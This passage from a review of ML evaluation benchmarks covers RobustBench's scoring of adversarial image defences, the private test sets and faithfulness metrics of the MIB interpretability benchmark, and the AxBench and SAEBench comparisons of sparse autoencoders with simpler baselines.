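A later case supports the ban on randomness. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), they claimed to have beaten the RobustBench leaderboard. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained a version from the public code and measured 61.8% robust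 accuracy under AutoAttack. A plain gradient search with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%. They then attacked a copy of the model that averaged the layers' predictions, and the resulting images lowered the real model's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over repeated runs lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps with a different error measure lowered it to 11.3%. They tested only 100 images, but a fall of 50 points is too large to be due to chance.

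Developers must also publish a paper about their method and give the organisers the trained model. The organisers may temporarily list a model they have not received, but they mark its score as unverified and can remove the entry later.

### How outside attacks lower a score

AutoAttack can still be too weak for a model that follows all the rules, so RobustBench flags an entry as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack uses less information than the gradient attacks and should rarely succeed where they fail, so a drop of this size probably means the gradients are misleading.

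Croce and colleagues added the flag because of k-Winners-Take-All, a defence whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than ten points of the drop. When the organisers ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

Anyone may submit a stronger result through a form on the project's GitHub page, including one from an adaptive attack, which is tailored to a single defence. The leaderboard shows each model's AutoAttack score beside its best known score, meaning the lowest that any accepted attack has produced, and ranks models by that lowest score. Of the four examples in the table below, the first three come from the 2024 copy. For the last, the AutoAttack score comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and the lower score from the package documentation.

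| Entry | AutoAttack score | Best known score |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MixedNUTS (2024) | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| MeanSparse, largest version (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Stable Neural ODE adds a new component to an existing robust model. Under AutoAttack alone, it would have ranked first in the 2024 table. But many images altered by a gradient attack on the existing model also fooled the new one, and the corrected result put it in twelfth place. The attack needed no new technique because the two models were similar enough to share weaknesses.

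The CIFAR-10 test images and AutoAttack's code are both public, so developers can test a defence privately as often as they like, change it, and submit only the version that does best. A hidden test set would make this harder, but RobustBench relies instead on letting anyone challenge the results. This is easy to do because most of the models are in a public collection, the Model Zoo, and a researcher can download one with two lines of code.

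The Model Zoo also helps researchers avoid overfitting their attacks to a few models. They used to test new attacks mostly on two well-known defended models, and on one of these the best attack now leads the runner-up by only 0.03 points. A lead that small may only mean that the attack suits that model, so a lead across dozens of models is better evidence that an attack is stronger.

Open challenge works only if somebody attacks the entries, and RobustML fell short on this. AutoAttack guarantees that every model gets at least one serious test. Developers may also send their model to the organisers privately, and then nobody else can attack it directly, so a private entry can keep an inflated score for longer than a public one.

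Outside attacks can also contain errors. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' study, a programming error let the altered images exceed the permitted limit by up to ten times. Fort, whose defence they were attacking, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues corrected their results and now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

### Have defences been tuned to AutoAttack?

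A developer who tries many designs and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may get a defence that works against AutoAttack but few other attacks. This resembles the overfitting from repeated use that Kaggle's private scores can reveal, except that the gain would disappear under a new attack rather than on new images.

The 2024 copy of the leaderboard is somewhat reassuring. Of its 95 entries, 14 had a best known score below their AutoAttack score, 12 of them by less than 0.4 points. Developers had trained almost all of these 12 models on attacked images (adversarial training). But these 12 lower scores came from the developers' own tests, and a hostile outsider might have tried harder. The other 81 scores may have stayed the same because the models were sound or because nobody attacked them seriously.

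There is also little sign of overfitting to the 10,000 images. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on other versions of CIFAR-10, and models with higher robust accuracy on the original images tended to have higher accuracy under attack on these too.

Defences that add a component to an already robust model have done worse. MeanSparse adds a step that removes small variations in a trained network's internal activity. Its largest version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. The package documentation now lists six MeanSparse models across its rankings, and each scores lower than an entry with the same architecture but without the step. Stable Neural ODE also ended up below the model it was based on, at 64.20% against 66.56%. These results are what one would expect if developers try many components and publish the ones that raise the AutoAttack score, though they do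 not prove that anyone deliberately tuned a defence to AutoAttack.

All four attacks in AutoAttack count any change of label as a success, and some defences exploit this. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes classifiers with extra "dummy" classes that draw in such attacks. An attack stops once it pushes a picture of a cat into the dummy class, but the defence does not treat that class as a real answer, so the attack does no harm. The three entry rules do not forbid extra classes, and the warning flag may not appear, because Square Attack has the same goal as the gradient searches.

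Stronger general attacks also exist now. *Auto-ART* cites one that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* presents another that did better in 95 of 105 comparisons, with about a sixteenth of the gradient calculations. These counts show how often AutoAttack misses something, but not how much. The small corrections in the 2024 table suggest that it misses little for ordinary adversarially trained models.

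Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack with fixed settings consistently outperformed it using similar compute. They have not replaced it, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. Replacing it would require retesting every model, and figures in older papers would no longer be comparable with new ones. The leaderboard's two columns avoid part of this problem, because the AutoAttack score stays comparable over the years while the best known score can include results from new attacks.

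### Scores since 2020

In late 2020 the top CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. The record rose to 66.56% with a model from March 2021, to 70.69% and then 71.07% with models from 2023, and to 73.71% with a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues. That model, a very large network called WideResNet-94-16, was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the rankings in June 2026.

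The leaderboard is far from saturated. The leading model labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, but permitted changes cause it to mislabel about a fifth of the test set.

It is harder to tell how much of the progress came from better methods. The 2020 record-holder's developers also entered a model with the same architecture but no additional training images, and it scored 57.14%. The extra data therefore added nearly nine points, more than the record rose between 2020 and 2024. RobustBench marks entries that used extra data, but it does not count computer-generated images as extra data and mentions them only in notes. The 2023 record-holders each used 50 million generated images. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) objects that the entries differ so much in architecture, training budget and synthetic data that the ranking cannot isolate the effect of a training method. It proposes a separate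 benchmark that holds these constant.

The baseline has a similar limitation. RobustBench's undefended classifier has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images, only about one point more than the leading robust model, so robustness seems to reduce accuracy very little. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%, and found an average gap of 12 points. The gap was 7.6 points against ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. This second comparison is a fairer measure of how much accuracy the defences sacrifice, but he had to substitute a related architecture for about half of the models.

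Critics have also questioned whether the score measures the right thing. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong and that a simple detector recognises AutoAttack's images almost perfectly. That result does not make the detector a safe defence, because an attacker who knew about it would try to evade it too. A more basic concern is that robust models can do worse than an undefended one on other kinds of image corruption. On 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog, the undefended classifier was right 74.4% of the time and three robust models only 22% to 39%, although adversarial training does help on average across many types of corruption. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

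### Who maintains it

RobustBench has no formal governing body that outsiders could appeal to. Its website's code has six contributors, and the academics who created the benchmark decide which models and attacks to accept. They have publicly corrected their own mistakes. In May 2022, they removed an unnecessary resizing step from a separate ImageNet test on blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures, and the top two models swapped places.

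The code, models and leaderboard were all still available in 2026, but there was little sign of active development. As of August 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the main code as March 2025. It lists the latest package release as April 2025, and that release was still the newest in May 2026. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard for his July 2026 study all date from 2024 or earlier.

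Corrections do not always reach the people who use the scores. Bunzel named MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but the package documentation already listed it at 73.10%, behind Bartoldson and colleagues' model. The documentation does not specify which attack lowered the score, and the main code repository has no changelog.

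## MIB: private test sets for mechanistic interpretability

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which 23 researchers released in April 2025, keeps some of its test data secret, whereas RobustBench publishes its test images and relies on outsiders to expose inflated scores. Developers had mostly tested their interpretability methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing, so it was hard to tell whether a new method was better than an old one. To create a lasting standard, Mueller and colleagues fixed the tasks, the models, the scoring and the altered inputs that researchers use to probe a model.

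MIB has two tracks, each with its own leaderboard. In the circuit localization track, a method has to find the components and connections that a model uses for a task. In the causal variable localization track, it has to find where the model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25.

### Tasks and models

Both tracks use four tasks. The first is completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, which researchers call indirect object identification. The second is adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits. The third is answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The fourth is answering school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which are split into an easy and a hard set. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two tasks because interpretability researchers had studied them heavily.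 They chose the other two, which had been studied less heavily, because they worried that a field that keeps returning to the same tasks will tune its methods to them. The variable track also uses RAVEL, a dataset of facts about cities.

The models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). All four have downloadable weights, which the methods need because they read and change a model's internal values. The circuit track also has a fifth, artificial model with a planted circuit.

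The organisers concentrate on combinations of task and model in which the model is right at least 75% of the time, because it makes little sense to look for the mechanism behind a task the model cannot do. GPT-2 completes 92% of the sentences about names correctly but answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions and 3% of the science questions. The arithmetic circuits leave out Gemma and Qwen because these models process numbers one digit at a time. The circuit leaderboard has 11 combinations, four of them on the name task.

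### Activation patching

MIB pairs "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with a counterfactual input that changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John", such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on both sentences and records every component's output, then runs the first sentence again with one component's output replaced by its value from the second. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls sharply, that component helped produce it.

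To test a whole circuit, the organisers overwrite every component outside it with the state that goes with "John". If the circuit produces the answer, the model should still give "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

Some researchers overwrite components with zeros or average values instead. Mueller and colleagues prefer counterfactual inputs because the overwritten components then take only values that the model produces. The choice of counterfactual also helps define the task. If the second sentence contained a random name, a circuit would only have to distinguish the right name from a random one, which is easier than identifying who received the apple. MIB therefore supplies a fixed counterfactual for every item, so that two teams cannot get different scores by choosing different counterfactuals.

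### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

Faithfulness, f, measures how far a circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one, on a scale where 0 is the network with every component overwritten and 1 is the full model. In the apple sentence, this margin, m, is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Suppose m is 3 for the full model, −3 with every component overwritten and 2.4 for the circuit. The circuit recovers 5.4 of the 6 points between −3 and 3, so f = 0.9. A circuit with m = 3.6 would have f = 1.1, because its margin is larger than the full model's. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that lower m in the full model.

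Researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted the components that help a model do well on a task, while others wanted every component that affects its behaviour, including the ones that cause mistakes. Mueller and colleagues gave each purpose its own score. They also wanted to grade a method and not a single circuit, so they measure faithfulness at several circuit sizes and plot it as a curve. If Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections, the scores are

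CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

Suppose a method has faithfulness 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 at sizes 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.030 + 0.075 + 0.300 + 0.525 = 0.93. The distances from 1 at the same points are 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which gives a CMD of 0.070 + 0.025 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.15. The overshoot at size 0.5 raises both numbers, which improves the method's CPR but worsens its CMD.

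CPR has no upper limit and can be far above 1. The leading baseline has a CPR of 3.20 on the name task in Gemma, which means that its circuits, averaged over all sizes, favor the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does. Its CMD there is only 0.04, which cannot come from the same circuits, because CMD is always at least the distance between CPR and 1. The baseline probably builds two sets of circuits from one list of importance scores, one using the most positive scores and the other using the largest scores of either sign.

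Both scores also give little weight to small circuits, the ones a person could hope to understand. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections), but half of the area lies between the last two. Circuits with 1% of the connections or fewer determine less than 2% of the score. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness up to 0.5% and perfect faithfulness from 1% upwards would still have a CMD of about 0.01, which would match the leading methods.

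### How private are the private test sets?

In the name task, Mueller and colleagues gave the private sentences different names, objects, places and sentence patterns from the public ones, so a circuit that works only for one kind of sentence should do badly on the private set.

For each combination of task and model, participants upload either nine circuits of increasing size or one file of importance scores from which the organisers build the nine. The organisers then run the model on the private items. Because participants can't submit guessed answers to individual questions, they can't use the simplest form of Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack. They could still repeatedly adjust their circuits in response to the scores, so each user may submit only twice a week. According to MIB's documentation, this limit is meant to discourage "hill-climbing" on the private set.

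Two of the private sets are only partly secret. The science questions come from a dataset that has been public since 2018, and removing MIB's public items from it would leave roughly the private ones. The arithmetic items come from a list of all possible sums and differences of one- and two-digit numbers, which anyone can regenerate. Knowing the items helps less than it would in an ordinary exam, because participants have to supply a circuit that produces the answers. They could still tune the circuit on those items, so the new names are a better safeguard.

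The private set for the multiple-choice task is also very small, with 50 items compared with 1,000 for the name task and for each kind of arithmetic. In the variable track, where the score is a percentage of correct outcomes, an accuracy of 50% on 50 items has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points. At 90%, it is about 4 points. Two methods tested on the same 50 questions share some of the sampling error, so the difference between them may be more precise than either score. Even so, a lead of two or three points amounts to one or two questions. At two submissions a week, a user could make 104 attempts a year on the same 50 items and gain several points by chance alone.

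### The first circuit results

The simplest way to find a circuit is to patch each connection in turn and keep the ones that matter most, but this needs a separate run of the model for each connection, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. EAP-IG refines this rough estimate by averaging gradients taken at several points between the original and counterfactual inputs. Mask-optimisation methods instead train an adjustable switch on each connection, with the aim of turning off as many connections as possible without changing the model's behaviour.

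A version of EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. Uniform gradient sampling, the mask method that Mueller and colleagues tested, came close on CMD but needed too much memory for the larger models. Both did far better than randomly chosen connections, which score about 0.7 on CMD. Methods that select whole components did worse than those that select single connections, partly because MIB counts all of a selected component's outgoing connections toward the circuit's size.

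Exact patching, the slow procedure that the gradient methods approximate, had a good CMD of 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 but an unexpectedly poor 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples to save time. They add that a deeper problem is that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

Measured by CMD, MIB was nearly saturated on two tasks at launch. The leading baseline scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the name task in all four models and 0.00 on arithmetic, although these results look better than they are because CMD neglects small circuits. The hard science questions left more room for improvement, with a best CMD of 0.18.

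### Finding a stored variable

A submission to the variable track begins with a proposed algorithm. In the one for addition, the model computes whether to carry a 1, stores the result somewhere, and uses it to work out the tens digit. To test a claim about where the model stores the carry, the organisers run the model on 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and on 30 + 47, which does not. They copy the part of the model's internal state that supposedly holds the carry from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect, counting only problems that the model gets right without a swap.

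The competing methods differ in how they divide up the hidden vector, the list of numbers that passes between a model's layers. The simplest selects individual numbers, which the benchmark calls neurons. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite the vector as a few active features out of a very large dictionary. Distributed alignment search is supervised and learns directions in the vector by training on swaps like the one above.

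Alignment search had the highest average accuracy on most variables. For the position of the right answer in the easy science questions, it reached 76% in Gemma, against 63% for neurons and 54% for autoencoder features. Part of this lead arises because alignment search trains directly on the quantity that MIB measures. The lead also shrinks or disappears when the methods are compared only at their best layers. For the answer letter in the same questions, neurons reached 99% at their best layer in Gemma, and alignment search reached 94% at its best layer.

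The comparison between autoencoder features and neurons is fairer, because the same supervised procedure selected both. Autoencoder features did no better than untransformed neurons, although many researchers had hoped that autoencoders would break a model's state into more meaningful parts. Mueller and colleagues note one exception, the variable for a city's continent in Gemma, where the autoencoder led by one point in the best layer. The result applies to two public collections of autoencoders, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and others might do better.

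### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a contest in 2025. Participants could choose which tasks and models to attempt and had from mid-May to 1 August to submit results (BlackboxNLP, *Shared Task*, 2025). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only four teams took part. Three teams submitted eight circuit methods, and the fourth submitted two methods for variables.

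One circuit team averaged the importance scores from several existing methods. Another recomputed the scores on many resampled versions of the training data and dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples. A third scored entire paths through the model instead of single connections. The table gives CMD scores on the private test sets. Lower scores are better, and a dash means nobody ran the method.

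| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Averaged scores (2025 entry) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Stable connections (2025 entry) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable, which overstates the CMD results. The entries covered nine of the 11 combinations and beat every earlier method in only two, by 0.01 each time. Two entries also failed badly in at least one combination. The stable-connections method scored 0.45 on the multiple-choice questions in Llama, and the path method scored 0.57 on the name task in Qwen, though it scored 0.02 on the same task in GPT-2.

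The entries did better on CPR, with new best scores in five of the nine combinations. On the name task in GPT-2, for example, averaging achieved a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. But once CPR exceeds 1, a higher score means more overshoot. On the multiple-choice questions in Llama, the highest CPR (1.87) came from an older method that selects whole components, and its CMD was more than three times the best CMD.

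The only team in the variable track added non-linear steps to alignment search. On RAVEL, average accuracy in Llama rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Accuracy did not improve for the carried 1 in addition. The published table of data splits lists a public and a private test set for the other tasks but only one test set for RAVEL, so the largest gains may not come from private test items. Arad and colleagues raise a more basic concern, that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can learn to compute a variable itself and so "find" it in a model that never represented it. MIB's score would not distinguish the two cases. The simpler of the team's two methods did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring.

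The contest also shows how small this field is. Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov helped create MIB and organise the contest, and they also co-authored the stable-connections entry. There is no sign that they used the private items to tune it, but a leaderboard that relies on a private test set is more convincing if people with access to that set do not compete.

### Use in 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the contest, and the organisers invited further entries. In August 2025, its code on Hugging Face, which hosts it, had five contributors. In 2026, researchers used MIB mainly as a public toolkit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) added a new way of calculating gradients to MIB's two best attribution methods and compared the results using CMD. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reused MIB's prompts and both its scores. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used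 MIB's data to study whether circuits also explain a model's mistakes. MIB is well suited to this because, of the 586 hard science questions in its public test set, Llama gets 122 wrong and Gemma 237.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) both report scores on the public test set. This is allowed and convenient, but it bypasses most of MIB's protection, because the submission limit and the private names affect only scores that go through the leaderboard.

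*Slaying the Hydra* also gives an example of how a method can suit a benchmark's scoring. It compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution, a rival from the same year that seems to have been developed mostly on MIB's circuit track. Matryoshka Attribution leads on CPR and JuntaLearner leads on CMD. The paper splits each method's CPR into the areas below and above the line f = 1, and finds that most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead lies above the line. The criticism comes from a competitor, but the calculation is simple, and the same split would be useful on the leaderboard.

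### Can faithfulness favour the worse circuit?

A more serious objection, which applies to faithfulness in general, is that overwriting everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. A circuit may therefore score highly because it works well under these unusual conditions. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this leads to wrong choices between circuits.

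They began with published circuits for four tasks: the name task, comparing years, completing the documentation of a Python function, and forming acronyms. They added ten small artificial models with planted circuits. They made many altered copies of each circuit by replacing some of its components, from a single one up to 75% of them, with the same number from outside the circuit. They then gave every copy two scores. Faithfulness (F) measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. Behaviour (Q) measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, even when that answer was wrong. A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

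The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs for three ways of overwriting the rest of the model when measuring F. The number in brackets is the average number of points of Q lost by trusting F in those pairs.

| Task | Values from another prompt | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1 (2.8) | 24.7 (6.3) | 19.5 (15.0) |
| Comparing years | 4.4 (1.2) | 6.2 (1.1) | 53.4 (25.5) |
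| Python documentation | 5.6 (1.5) | 12.7 (3.6) | 18.6 (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8 (4.0) | 20.2 (15.7) | 33.8 (25.5) |

No search algorithm produced these copies, so the fault lies in the score. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits from four real discovery methods, the misranking rate with values from another prompt rose to between 13.2% and 24.4%. They also selected 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the full model's signals to the circuits, which reversed 96 of them. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the problem, at least in the selected cases.

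MIB overwrites components with values from a matched counterfactual prompt, so the first column is the closest to its procedure. The rates in that column are low, and most losses are small. A difference of one to four points between two circuits tested on 100 prompts may be partly chance, though Geng and colleagues counted 333 misranked pairs with a loss of at least five points across the four language-model tasks. The much higher rates for overwriting with zeros support Mueller and colleagues' decision to use only values that the model actually produces.

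Q is also subject to the distortion that Geng and colleagues criticise in F, because they measure it by overwriting the rest of the model with values from other prompts. Q depends only on the top answer, whereas F compares all the probabilities, so the two will sometimes disagree even if both are reasonable measures. In Q's favour, the planted circuits reproduce between 97% and 100% of their models' answers, and circuits generally do worse as more of their original components are replaced. But a circuit can give the same answers as a model for different reasons, so a high Q does not show that the circuit is the mechanism the model uses.

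MIB ranks methods by an average over many circuit sizes and items, so some of the errors in single comparisons should cancel out, and the percentages cannot be read as error rates for its leaderboard. The errors would not cancel if one method consistently produced circuits that tolerate overwriting unusually well. A method that optimises faithfulness directly is the most likely to do this, and the higher misranking rates among circuits from real discovery methods are consistent with that concern.

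Standardizing how components are overwritten makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show that the chosen way is right. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, points out that changing how components are overwritten can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, and that every research group's code does it differently. MIB solves the second problem. Mueller and colleagues partly anticipated the first, writing that no choice of m is perfect and that they had no automatic way to check whether a circuit in an ordinary model includes everything relevant. This is partly why they included the artificial model.

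### Keeping the same four models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, but keeping them has advantages. A score from 2025 means the same thing in 2026 because the weights are public and nobody can change them, unlike those of a commercial model behind a company's website. Researchers can check a new circuit in GPT-2 against earlier detailed studies of that model. Gemma and Llama come with public autoencoders that would be expensive to train again for another model. University groups can also afford to run models of this size, though Arad and colleagues think limited computing power may explain some of the gaps in the contest results.

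The main drawback is that success on these models may not carry over to the ones people use. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 may work qualitatively differently from larger models trained on more data. Some methods are already impractical at 8 billion parameters, where exact patching takes too long and uniform gradient sampling needs too much memory. A ranking based on the smaller models would therefore favour methods that are impractical on large ones.

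A less obvious limitation is that MIB has private sentences but no private model. Participants can study the four networks for as long as they like and submit circuits tuned to each one. The private test set therefore shows whether a circuit works on new sentences in the same network, but not whether the method that found it would work on a network the method's developers had never seen. To test that, the organisers would need to collect code instead of circuits and run it themselves on an undisclosed model, which would cost far more.

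Outside studies provide some of this evidence. *Circuit Fingerprints* tested EAP and EAP-IG on Llama 3.2 1B, a model outside MIB, and EAP-IG had the lower CMD on all three tasks. This agrees with MIB's overall ranking, although Llama 3.2 1B is from the same family as one of MIB's models. On the multiple-choice task, EAP-IG scored 0.05 and EAP scored 0.13, whereas on MIB's larger Llama EAP-IG had done worse, with 0.14 against EAP's 0.09. Mueller and colleagues accept that any set of models will be incomplete. A sensible compromise would be to keep the four current models for comparison and add a newer one in each labelled version, which would require running the older methods again.

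### A call for continuous review

MIB can rank methods for finding circuits, but most interpretability papers make claims about how a particular model works, and a leaderboard doesn't cover those. In June 2026, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues called for a public system to keep checking such claims after publication (*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*). They give the example of two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study showed that both were partly right and that they could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

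The proposal has three parts. The first is a website where researchers can post and discuss results that rarely become papers, such as replications, failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments. The second is a set of guidelines that the community would draw from these discussions and keep revising, such as running a method on a randomised network or trying several kinds of altered prompt. The third is software that records which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If an assumption or experiment turned out to be wrong, the software would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims.

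Lan and colleagues say their platform shares principles with MIB's leaderboards, and it would fill a gap in them. MIB's contest rules cover how to submit a circuit but not how to challenge one, whereas RobustBench has a form through which anyone can lower a model's score with a stronger attack. The finding that most of a leading method's CPR advantage is overshoot appeared in a competitor's paper, so someone who reads only the MIB leaderboard won't see it.

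One objection is that formal standards could discourage new ideas in a young field. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing them should never count as proof that a study is right. Another objection is that practical success is enough, so an explanation that lets researchers steer a model's behaviour needs no audit. Lan and colleagues answer that someone still has to define successful steering and test it on cases that weren't used to develop it.

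Participation is a bigger obstacle. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking other people's work takes time and does little for a researcher's career. They hope public reviewer profiles and credit for partial contributions will help, and they point to the lively technical discussions on the forum LessWrong. But RobustML got too few tests from its volunteers, and MIB's contest attracted only four teams. The platform had no users when Lan and colleagues proposed it, and they left open who would govern it and how anyone would enforce its guidelines.

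## Simple baselines and planted answers: AxBench, SAEBench and AuditBench

MIB ranks interpretability methods against one another, but the best of them could still do worse than a much simpler technique. Detecting a concept inside a model with 85% accuracy is impressive if guessing gets 50%, but not if counting words gets 90%.

Researchers use a few standard baselines. Random features, which are untrained directions in the model's internal state, show how high a score chance alone can produce. Comparing a method with single neurons shows whether its way of dividing up that state improves on the raw numbers. The difference between two averages is the average internal state over texts with a concept minus the average over texts without it. With plain prompting, researchers just ask the model, without using its internal state.

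Most of the argument has been about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which in MIB did no better than single neurons. An SAE approximates a model's hidden vector x as

x ≈ Σ zⱼdⱼ,

where each feature dⱼ is a direction and most of the strengths zⱼ are zero. Researchers usually have a language model label each feature with the concept it seems to stand for.

### AxBench: detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with simpler methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it. The 500 concepts come from the published labels of Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2, so an SAE supposedly has a feature for each one.

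For detection, a language model wrote texts that contain each concept and texts that do not, including hard cases that use a related word in another sense. Most methods could learn from 144 labelled examples, and each then rated about 72 new texts. The score (AUROC) is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher rating than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guesswork. The difference-in-means method computes

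w = mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻),

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the hidden vectors from texts with and without the concept, and rates a new text by how far its vectors point along w.

For steering, the researcher adds a multiple of w, or of the SAE's feature, to the hidden vectors while the model answers everyday instructions. A judge model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. The researcher uses five of the ten instructions to choose the multiple, and only the other five count towards the final result.

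| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The detection gap is mostly a labelling problem. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and picked whichever feature best separated the 144 labelled texts, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. The word-count baseline scores 0.914 without using anything inside the model, because texts that a language model writes about a concept contain telltale words. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method gives insight into the model.

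Better feature selection did not help with steering, where prompting won easily. Difference in means beat the SAEs but still scored only 0.239 out of 2. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, was the only internal method that came near fine-tuning. It learns one direction for both concept detection and steering from labelled examples.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal. They labelled SAE features by matching them to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. With labels from several of the forums, steering scored about as well as Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline, although prompting still did better. The comparison favours the SAEs, because the fine-tuning score comes from Wu and colleagues' original 500 concepts. The new concepts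 were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. A random sample of features with their old labels scored about as badly as before. The results show that a well-labelled minority of features can steer a model, but not that SAEs match fine-tuning on the same concepts.

### SAEBench and near-random features

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs mainly with each other, applying eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One metric measures how well a language model still predicts text when the SAE's approximation replaces the model's hidden vector. Another, automated interpretability, has a language model describe a feature and then predict from the description which new texts will activate it. Sparse probing checks whether one or a few features are enough to recognise a concept such as a person's profession. RAVEL edits features to change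 one fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, and checks whether related facts stay the same, such as that people there speak French.

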